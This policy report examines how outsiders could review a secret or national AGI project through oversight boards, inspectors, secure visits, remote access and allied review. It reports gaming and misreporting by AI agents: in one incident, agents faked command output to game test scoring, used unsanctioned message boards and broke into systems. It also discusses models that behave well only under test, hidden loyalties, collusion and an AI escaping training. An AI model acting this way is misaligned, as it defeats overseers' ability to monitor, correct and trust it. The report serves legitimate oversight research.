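The security demands would make it hard to recruit outside safety reviewers. Under Harris and Harris's proposal, staff would hand over their phones and laptops for inspection and work at sites far from cities. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone, including testers who only typed prompts. Harris and Harris acknowledge that security requires the group in control to stay small. They recommend that the United States publicly commit to "as much transparency and oversight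 as we can", yet they also list public-records requests among the leaks that a remote site would help to avoid, and they don't explain how to reconcile the two.

Harris and Harris think private background checks could be faster and more thorough than the government's, and they would expand the program that lets national laboratories employ foreigners. This could help reviewers, since slow clearances made the largest difference in the earlier estimate of the reviewer pool. But they also want closer scrutiny of people with family or money in China, which would exclude some good testers, including American citizens.

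### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse promises four priorities for a government project but names only three. The project should keep assessing how hard it is to align AI with human intentions, keep open the option of giving up the race, and plan from the start for the world after AGI. She then proposes seven safety features:

1. Reporting rules and protected channels that carry warnings to the project's leaders
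2. Procedures for pausing the work
3. A board with legal power over major decisions
4. An internal audit team, and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe
5. A division that follows rival countries' progress and plans for crises
6. A project to develop ways of verifying international agreements on AI
7. A plan, with limits, for letting AI do the project's research

The proposed safeguards would work together if something went wrong. Suppose a technician notices a model trying to break out of its training environment. The technician can ask a designated colleague to stop the run. This colleague doesn't interact with the model while on duty, so that the model can't manipulate them. Within an hour, the technician might have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seems credible, it goes to the board and a senior official a few hours later. Before training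 resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting. The board decides if nobody has settled the matter at a lower level.

The board would also have to approve the largest model, by more than a simple majority, before and after its main training, before the project uses it internally, and before it gets access to more systems or data. Congress would give board members the same access to data centers, staff and information as contractors who work there. The members would be civilians with specific knowledge of catastrophic AI risks, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for them at CAISI, METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI.

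Her main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but she would give the AI board binding powers. The Energy Department's work continued after the nuclear board lost its quorum, but the AI project would have to stop because its board could not approve the next checkpoint. The administration would therefore have a strong reason to fill empty seats.

The president would nominate the members, as for the nuclear board, and might choose people likely to agree. Legal independence may not protect members once they are appointed. Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the proposal's other model, said that President Trump fired him without cause in June 2025.

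The plan is broadly compatible with tight security, because reviewers would go to the model and wouldn't need to take anything away. An air gap would complicate the president's power more than the board's, because it would rule out a remote off switch and the president would have to send a shutdown order to someone on site. Staffing is a bigger problem. Five board members, an audit team, a risk team and panels to hear dissent could easily use up the roughly 17 reviewers in the earlier midpoint estimate. Anyone who left METR to join would also leave one fewer tester outside the project.

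Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges two other weaknesses. A saboteur could stop training by pretending to be worried about safety, so her rules require senior staff to approve longer pauses. And nobody yet knows how to write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. She thinks the project should accept that, but a government that had started it to beat China might well refuse.

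### One project or several

Some supporters of a national project want to merge all the leading companies into it. In a 2024 analysis, Forethought found it very unclear whether this would help, but guessed that centralization was "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

A merger would remove the pressure on American companies to race each other. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as an advantage because a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful competitor would ignore it. Forethought replies that regulation could achieve much of this, that teams inside one project might still race, and that China might speed up in response. Competition also gives companies reasons to publish safety research and examine each other's systems.

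For outside review, the loss of independent experts seems the most important concern. Los Alamos and Livermore can check each other's warheads because they are separate laboratories. If AI companies merged into one national project, fewer people outside it would have both the skill to expose wrongdoing and a reason to do it. Forethought's worst example of wrongdoing is a secret loyalty, in which someone trains the AI to serve one person or group while it appears to serve everyone. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a national project may draft many or even most of the companies' employees, which would turn potential critics into insiders.

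Forethought could not determine whether one project would be more secure than several. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better help from the government, but it would attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government could also require strong security from separate companies, so protecting model weights is not by itself a good reason to merge them.

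Forethought mentions a compromise in which a central project would do only the main training and the safety tests, then share models close to its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Outside testers could examine those versions, but not the most capable model.

### Allies and shareholders as a check

Forethought's international project would imitate Intelsat, the organization that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, its four English-speaking intelligence partners, and four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later.

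The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, giving them and the United States a combined 67%, just over two-thirds. Approving a training run is not listed as a major decision, although the members would have to agree on a general safety policy by a two-thirds vote.

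No coalition could outvote the United States. The other founders' real power would be physical, because leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centers. The note's author doubts that the US government would accept this and suggests that each country might control only its own share of the chips.

The draft treaty requires extensive tests to minimize the risk of losing control of AGI, but it does not specify who would run them. Eight allied governments with money at stake would be more independent than an American inspector general, but they would need technical staff to use that independence. The treaty gives them no right to send inspectors, though its security rules, which would divide the encrypted weights among the founders, don't rule inspectors out.

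Bostrom's model is closest to the present system. Foreigners could buy shares, including some with voting rights, and the host government would promise not to seize the company. The government could still block a dangerous product or stop development until the company met safety standards. If events moved too fast for ordinary regulation, it could place officials inside the company or create an oversight board. Bostrom treats the details of safety rules as outside the paper's scope.

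He compares AGI companies with defense contractors, which the government controls closely without owning. Relying on shareholders for oversight has a weakness here, because American rules can limit foreign investors' votes and what they may learn about a defense company. As an AGI company became more important to national security, its foreign owners would probably learn less about it. They might still receive the profits but lose most of their ability to notice a problem.

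### Public research and secret weights

Unlike a secret national project, Plan A would make AI development open while maintaining security. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". A supplement, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, explains how this could work.

Companies would do their research in guarded data centers while American and Chinese auditors watched. One database would hold the weights, the models' internal activity and some of the training data, and no human could read it directly. A second would hold almost everything else, including the code and the AI systems' written reasoning. Anyone could buy computing time inside these centers, run an experiment on a partly trained model, and receive the results. This would give outsiders much of what white-box testers need without letting them take a copy of the model.

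To prevent theft, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and publishes a copy of all data that leaves. At that rate, a thief who disguised model weights as ordinary research could take out a terabyte in less than 12 days, so the design depends heavily on somebody reading the published copies.

The supplement compares this arrangement with two more secretive ones. Under "filtered transparency", researchers work inside a secure boundary and auditors send out redacted reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors live on site and can neither leave nor send messages out. The supplement estimates that about 67% of the new knowledge about building AI would leak under full openness, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security.

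These figures are rough guesses by people who admit they are not security experts. For the middle figure, they expect most leaks to come from researchers who carry ideas out in their heads, not from the auditors' reports. If they are right, any secret project that lets its staff go home at night would gain little security by keeping out a few auditors. The sealed site protects secrets much better, but the public would have to trust auditors who could tell it almost nothing.

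Plan A has had a mixed reception. Lawfare, which publishes on national security law, interviewed Kokotajlo about it at length. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR staff member called full openness a "very tall order" because it would eliminate extremely valuable company secrets and much of America's lead over China. The writer expects a more limited system based on third-party auditing. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that publishing research is partly the opposite of securing systems against hackers, and is hard to reverse.

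Another critic, in a reply also titled *AI 2040*, welcomed the openness but complained that the agreement has no decision procedures, even though American and Chinese regulators would need to agree on what to ban. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that anyone could check the regulators' work, since the evidence behind a ban would be public. However, checking a decision is easier than getting two rival governments to reach one.

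### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a large government AI program, the Genesis Mission, which officials compare with the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models in one platform. The department is to train models for science and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The next month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed agreements to take part.

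The program is still far from a national AGI project. The order sets scientific goals and does not mention AGI, and the companies continue to train their own frontier models. But the program gives the Energy Department computing power, experience and ties to the leading developers, all of which Harris and Harris's plan would need.

The order provides more for security than for safety review. It requires the department to vet users and follow the rules on classification and cybersecurity. The energy secretary must report to the president each year on the platform's operation and scientific results. No outside body has to check whether the models or agents are dangerous. The nuclear safety board can't do this, because its authority covers only defense nuclear facilities.

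### What is known about Chinese state AI

China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. The state has had a national AI plan since 2017 and supports research centers such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which publishes some of its work on dangerous capabilities. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, for intelligence work.

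Harris and Harris think China may be moving towards a secret national AGI project, but their evidence doesn't show that it has one. They point to one trillion yuan in financing that the state-owned Bank of China promised to the AI industry, which could just as well be ordinary industrial policy. They also cite reports that DeepSeek took some employees' passports to protect secrets. This suggests that the government or the company values the work highly, but it doesn't show what the work is for.

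Misjudging a rival's progress could be dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on false beliefs about German and Soviet progress. She proposes that a separate intelligence team track China's work, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

Outsiders can test the Chinese models whose weights are public, and CAISI has tested DeepSeek's. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow rules issued in 2023, and many must undergo a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. The rules do not apply to organizations that develop or use such systems without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a purely internal government or military model. China has an AI safety association, formed in 2025 from several research institutions to work with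 foreign counterparts. There is no public record of any foreign tester examining an unreleased Chinese state system.

Under Plan A, the United States and China would each place auditors in the other's data centers. A year earlier, Harris and Harris had asked national security professionals about such cooperation and found none who took it seriously.

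## Ways to let outsiders review secret AI

Few plans for a national AGI project explain how outsiders would get access to review it. A government could keep a pool of cleared reviewers, station inspectors on site, or invite testers to visit its secure facility. It could also let reviewers query the model remotely, run tests that hide each side's secrets from the other, publish unclassified summaries, or ask an ally to do the review. Companies have tried versions of most of these methods to protect their own secrets. Nearly all the evidence comes from those trials, because no government is publicly known to have let outsiders examine a secret frontier model of its own.

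### The RUSI framework

The most systematic study of the dangers of outside access is the May 2026 framework by Hurel and colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). They consulted 39 people from AI companies, evaluators, governments and cybersecurity, through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations. They sorted the dangers into seven categories. Someone could steal the model, learn enough to build a similar one, tamper with it or get around its safeguards. People could also expose secrets by accident, lose control of a tester's login, or leave a tester's access open after the work ends.

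Hurel and colleagues compare these dangers with six types of access, from sending prompts to reading the model's internals, training data or hardware details. (Their detailed tables split the six further.) They rate each combination low, medium or high, where "high" means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. Permission to change the weights came out as the most dangerous type, and sending prompts as one of the least. They then list safeguards:

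| Danger | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure hardware, no exports, logged sessions, screened staff |
| Learning how to rebuild it | Access limited to the task, review of the tester's queries |
| Getting around safeguards | Isolated environments, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that block data leaks, training, a duty to report incidents |
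| Stolen logins | Hardware keys, monitoring for unusual activity |
| Access left open | Automatic expiry, a checklist for ending access |

The paper's table of safeguards has no separate row for tampering, which is odd given how the paper rates permission to change the weights. The list is otherwise sensible and would be familiar to any government security officer. A secret state project would probably already have stricter versions of most of these safeguards.

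Meta's 2023 release of LLaMA is a good argument for never handing out a model's weights. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the whole model ended up on a file-sharing network.

The framework covers only closed models from private developers, and only reviewers who are not regulators. Google supported the work and has a stake in its conclusions, because outsiders test Google's models. Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions, so the study doesn't read like a case for keeping testers out. But they decline to define how much access is sufficient, the question developers have most reason to leave open. The risk ratings are expert judgments, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical.

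The bigger limitation for a state project is that the framework depends on the developer agreeing to a review. None of the safeguards would help a reviewer the government refuses to let in.

### A standing pool, and the research-center proposal

Giving reviewers security clearances before they are needed would remove the largest obstacle in the earlier estimate of the reviewer pool. The reviewers could then do any kind of test that the project allowed. Secrecy would be weaker, because a few dozen more people would know secrets worth stealing. JASON, a pool of this kind, has lasted for decades, but its summer studies are too slow for AI.

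Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) proposes using people at federally funded research and development centers, most of whom already have clearances. These centers are nonprofit or university-run institutions that do research for government agencies. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

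Her plan addresses the secret testing under Executive Order 14409, in which the NSA helps write the test and decides which models reach the threshold. The agencies would still write the test. When a developer volunteered a model, the Pentagon would assign a center, and the developer would give that center direct access. The center would test the model on isolated computers, keep complete logs, and send the government a classified report. For each standard, the center would report that the model exceeded the threshold, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The NSA's director would then decide.

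The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. It guesses that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, including 20 to 30 for the testing itself. That works out to between eight months and two years of one person's testing time per model. The Federation acknowledges that its figures are very rough.

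The centers would be much less independent of the government than of AI companies. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies can't easily buy influence over them. This makes them better placed than a private evaluator that hopes a company will invite it back. But agencies responsible for carrying out the order sponsor all four centers, and the NSA sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A center also has to disclose its activities fully to its sponsor. A separate proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, presents the long partnership between a center and its agency as an advantage because it "ensures alignment". Such alignment is good in a contractor, but it is worrying if the center is supposed to act as an auditor.

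Liu concedes that the centers are "not perfectly insulated" and argues that they would still improve on the present arrangement. She is probably right about commercial models, because a center has no product to sell and its logs would make it harder for the NSA's director to ignore a result without explanation. But the centers would apply the government's test without anyone asking them whether it is the right one, and nobody outside the government would see the report.

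If the model belonged to the government, the sponsor would be paying for a review of its own work or a close partner's. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by funding the centers separately for these reviews and requiring them to send their reports to the intelligence committees. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order*, the executive order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role.

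### Resident inspectors

Inspectors who work at a site every day can notice things nobody thought to put in a briefing. They hear complaints, see which rules people ignore, and can check whether a promised repair happened. They also learn a lot that is unrelated to safety. The government has been willing to accept this from the nuclear safety board's inspectors at weapons plants.

AI companies began trying something similar in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research.

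The access turned out to be much narrower than an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who was not on an approved list contacted Apollo's assessors, the assessors had to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

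OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. The assessors got access to some internal models and sensitive research tools. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the partners are credible and the project is worthwhile, but that it plainly falls short of Altman's promise.

The approved list is the most troubling of these limits. An employee with a concern would have to raise it in front of the employer, only weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR. A secret project would have a similar list by default, because inspectors could discuss the work only with people managers had cleared them to meet. Congress would need to give inspectors a legal right to speak privately with any cleared employee.

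### Visits to the developer's secure facility

A visiting team can see very sensitive material without taking any of it away. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best example so far. Wijk and colleagues showed how many agents took part and found that agents had faked command output in more than 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined. The faking mostly seemed aimed at the automatic scoring of the agents' hacking test, and only rarely at deceiving people. All the fakes the investigators saw were tests of the trick and were easy to spot.

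But OpenAI had limited the inquiry to July 7–13. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. The visitors had no permission to investigate whether the company should have stopped the agents then, which is arguably the most important question about the affair. They also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it came out.

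The visitors also depended heavily on AI to read the transcripts. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* noted that, according to the full report, the visitors used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's expense, and one of the AI analysts described an act without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The visitors caught that mistake and saw no sign that it was deliberate, but they could not have checked every summary by hand.

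One commenter argued against calling such a report independent because the company could redact it and refuse to invite the investigators back. This seems too harsh, since OpenAI published findings that embarrassed it and allowed two return visits. But the concern about future invitations is valid, and it would apply more strongly to a government. METR has since asked for broader access in such cases, including running the models involved and analyzing their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

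Reviewers can also use visits to test a company's defenses. In October, METR reported that a pilot exercise had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

METR's longest known visit was to Anthropic, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked there from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica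 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that even this team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

### Remote access without the weights

Black-box and grey-box testers often don't need to visit the developer, because they can work with the model over a secure connection while it stays on the developer's computers. This is enough to test safeguards and many dangerous abilities, but testers learn little about how the developer uses the model or whether staff ignore warnings.

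The weights are fairly safe under this arrangement, but a tester who collected enough answers could use them to train an imitation of the model. Developers can limit and review the queries to prevent that. Commercial developers also usually decide when testers get access and how much. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry's own body, says developers may arrange outside assessment "where appropriate".

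The government could connect an air-gapped model to a secure room at another laboratory over a classified network, so that a cleared tester in California wouldn't have to move to a remote site. This would make the model less secure than full isolation would. It would also let the project record every prompt, and managers who know a tester's questions can train the model to pass the test.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

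Anthropic and the NNSA faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to detect customers seeking help building a nuclear bomb, but it was not allowed to know many of the facts needed to recognize a dangerous question. The NNSA knew those facts but could not read customers' private conversations.

Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the NNSA worked together without either having to show the other its secrets. NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that was safe to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial conversations, ran the classifier on them, and sent the results to the NNSA to check. They repeated this several times.

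The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful examples and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the examples were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so if the figures cover all of them, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless examples could still have a true rate of wrongly flagging harmless content of up to nearly 4%.

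That matters because real weapons questions are rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is truly worrying and the classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. False alarms would outnumber real alarms by about 100 to 1. By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a limited share of Claude's traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, but a further step, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

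This is a success, but the government was helping to check a company. To check a government's model, the roles would have to be reversed, with an outside evaluator keeping its questions secret and the government keeping its model secret. Specialized chips can in principle protect both. They keep data encrypted while they process it and produce a signed record of which program they ran. The evaluator's questions would run on the government's model only inside the chip, and both sides would receive only an agreed set of scores.

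Hurel and colleagues recommend such hardware but don't describe a trial, and there seems to be no public account of anyone evaluating a frontier model this way while keeping each side's material fully hidden from the other. Even if the method works, it suits fixed questions better than exploration. A tester who receives only a score can't follow up on a strange answer, and would need some other proof that the model in the chip was the one in use.

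### Unclassified summaries of classified findings

A summary can tell the public what reviewers found, though it does not help them find anything. The Drell panel's report on nuclear weapons informed the public well, but the blacked-out summary of JASON's plutonium study shows how an agency can prevent this through redaction. METR's work at Anthropic is a newer test of this approach, because METR could compare a public document with the private version.

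In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, adding that this was more likely to be too high than too low but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence contained nothing false, but it was more reassuring than the evidence.

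The difference also affected a safety judgment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a statement about the redactions and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the conclusions, but they know roughly how much they are taking on trust. A state project could copy this fairly easily. Reviewers would write the summary themselves, and the government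 could delete secrets but not the reviewers' statement that it had deleted something important.

### Review by an allied state

An ally such as Britain already has cleared staff, secure buildings and agreements for exchanging secrets, and its testers do not answer to the American president. UK AISI could run almost any test an American body could. The United States would have to accept the risk that a foreign intelligence service learns how to use or attack the model.

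Britain confirmed the secret cryptography findings in December 2026, which suggests that review by an ally can work when the US government wants it to. But the US government decides whether that review happens, as its short-lived request to keep new models from UK AISI showed. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* draws a similar lesson from the June export controls, which cut allied users off from Anthropic's newest models overnight.

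The European Union has firmer powers on paper. A published law lets its AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so. But the law exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it would not cover a secret American project. An ally that depends on American intelligence and models may also hesitate to announce that one of those models is dangerous.

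### What ten reviewers could find in 30 days

Suppose a secret project admits ten cleared reviewers for 30 days, the longest the government may hold a model under Executive Order 14409. Ten people would be more than half of the 17 in the earlier midpoint estimate. The reviewers work on site with grey-box access. They can run the model with its safeguards on or off, read its written reasoning, train a copy further, and see the developer's own test results. They cannot read the weights or the training data, or see how staff use the model.

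Thirty days contain about 21 working days. If the team spends four of them getting its tools through the air gap and four writing a report and clearing it with security staff, it has 13 left, or 130 person-days. That is close to the roughly 140 that METR spent at Anthropic, and far more than the 18 that the Hugging Face investigators spent on site.

How rare a fault could they catch? If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

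1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 10,000 test runs, the team would almost certainly see a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs. It would have a 63% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. An agency that gave the model a million tasks a day would encounter the one-in-a-million fault about once a day. These figures assume that the tests resemble real work and that someone recognizes the fault. Ten people can't read 10,000 long transcripts, so an AI would have to sort them. At the Hugging Face investigation's cost of about $300 per transcript, sorting them would cost $3 million, although most test runs would be much shorter than the transcripts in that investigation.

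| Fault | Would the team find it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that fail against known kinds of attack | Very probably |
| A strong ability to hack | Probably |
| Help with biological weapons | Only if the team includes a specialist |
| Breaking rules to finish a hard task | Probably, unless it is very rare |
| Agents cooperating through a system nobody meant them to use | Probably not, unless the tests copy the project's real network |
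| Good behavior only when the model suspects a test | Perhaps, if its written reasoning gives it away |
| A hidden loyalty that a secret phrase activates | Almost certainly not |
| Managers who ignore warnings | No |
| A fault added by retraining on day 31 | No |

White-box access would make reviewers more likely to find hidden loyalties and models that behave well only under test, but it would not make either search reliable. It would also put all ten reviewers under the strictest security rules. A month of the project's usage logs and private interviews with staff might be a better choice. They would give the team a chance of finding the cooperating agents and the ignored warnings, and nobody could use them to copy the model.

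The project could address the problem in the last row by letting two or three of the reviewers return for a few days after each major update. They would already have clearances and approved tools, so they could start testing on the first morning.

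## Does secrecy make AI safer or more dangerous overall?

In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that anyone building AGI should let at least 10,000 outside researchers use the models. By the standards of recent outside reviews, even ten reviewers would be a large team. Kokotajlo would still keep the weights secret. Since even a strong critic of secrecy wants some of it, whether secrecy makes AI safer depends largely on which information a project protects and how many people it trusts with it.

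### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo predicts that whoever builds AGI first will hide it for some months. In 2025 he guessed that companies usually announced a new frontier ability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected a longer delay for AGI, because its developers would fear public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies have a strong reason to save their best models for their own research, because the first company to automate AI research may keep extending its lead. Their argument has held up fairly well. According to *Model access for third parties*, the most powerful internal models were not available to the public at any price in late June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic released strong new models within weeks, but outsiders can't tell how much better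 the unreleased ones were.

Kokotajlo then expects only a few dozen people to be responsible for checking whether the AI is aligned. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would decide which concerns to take seriously. They might have to judge whether good behavior proves anything about an AI smart enough to fake it. Engineers might propose a redesign that would let people follow the AI's thoughts but would take time and money and make the system less powerful. A group in a hurry would have a reason to decide the redesign was unnecessary.

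Engineers in other fields can recover from this sort of misjudgment because they see the failure. Kokotajlo gives the example of SpaceX, which corrects its simulations and tries again after a rocket explodes. An AI with the wrong aims might hide the fault until nobody could correct it. In a July 2026 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he again said that developers have no reliable, fast feedback about failures of this kind.

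In his 2025 essay, Kokotajlo wrote that a secret project would most likely produce a misaligned AGI that its leaders believed was aligned. If the AI were aligned, he feared that the small group in charge would have unprecedented power over everyone else. His percentages for the possible outcomes are not much use, because their labels don't match his list and they add up to 95%.

Kokotajlo argues that leaders wouldn't bring in more experts because each one could leak. He also expects the president to know the secret and to see any whistleblower as a traitor. Companies have been more willing to admit outsiders than this suggests, since METR has examined internal models at four of them. But few outsiders have gotten in, and those who did have worked under restrictions.

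*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, describes what those restrictions were like. For months, only a tiny group inside METR could see and discuss everything the companies had provided for its *Frontier Risk Report*. One employee worked alone on a red-teaming exercise inside a company and hid its progress from his own manager for three weeks. The evaluators also had to justify every question in advance by showing how it related to misalignment, so they couldn't just ask a company to describe its training in detail. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

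Once METR could talk to a wider range of people, many new considerations came up. This account comes from one insider who would like more access, but it suggests that admitting a few experts while forbidding them to talk to colleagues loses much of the benefit.

Safety researchers also lack access for reasons other than fear of leaks. Anthropic first shared its Mythos model with organizations responsible for critical software and infrastructure. *Model access for third parties* points out that a safety group could not have joined them by improving its security.

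Kokotajlo also argues that secrecy fails against the people it is meant to stop. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did, and he expects the Chinese government to learn the main facts about an American AGI project too. His argument is persuasive about a project's existence and the abilities of its AI, but less so about the details of how to build that AI, which a rival might get only in part. American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so publishing those details could speed up competitors at home, including those that release their models' weights.

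He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The lower figure is easy to believe. If a secret project had 30 safety staff, ten times as many would be 300, fewer than the equivalent of roughly 600 to 1,200 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. A thousand times as many would be 30,000, at least 25 times the whole field. At that scale, most of the extra work would have to come from newcomers or AI systems, and somebody would have to sort their good warnings from their mistaken ones.

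Kokotajlo used to believe openness was bad for humanity. He thought it would start an intense race, which a developer willing to cut corners would win, and that the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He says he is not confident in this view and is even less sure which policies should follow from it.

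He suggests policies that are a compromise. The public would know what the newest systems can do, and scientists could study them and criticize the developer's safety case, but terrorists could not get the weights. Once a model passed certain scores, its developer would have to keep publishing its best internal results. The 10,000 researchers would have access under heavy monitoring. Employees could publicly criticize the safety case without permission.

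Kokotajlo concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's complaint that under the AI Futures Project's later Plan A, "a cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. Openness would not remove such a group, but it would give outsiders a better chance of noticing its mistakes.

### The case for keeping secrets

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run it anywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of AI systems skilled at hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. A theft can therefore do great harm even if the developer is careful and its model is well behaved.

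Training methods are harder to protect, because a researcher can memorize an idea and take it elsewhere. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* fears that researchers will discover and publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Governments could then no longer control AI by controlling large data centers. The commenter wants restrictions on publishing and teaching the most advanced algorithms, like those the United States has placed on military radar since the Second World War. Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, but governments could not undo its publication.

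Secrecy could also give a developer time to be careful. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), points out that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. If engineers can install an essential safety mechanism only after finishing the rest of the AI, and the installation takes six months, a developer with a year's lead can do the work and still be first, but one with a month's lead cannot. The more close competitors there are, the more likely one of them is to skip the work. A safety measure that made the AI a hundred times slower would create the same problem.

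A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months in 2026. Six months of safety work would use up most of that. But a lead makes AI safer only if the developer uses it for safety work, which a government racing China might not do. Publishing the methods would still leave some of the lead, because part of it comes from America's advantage in computing power.

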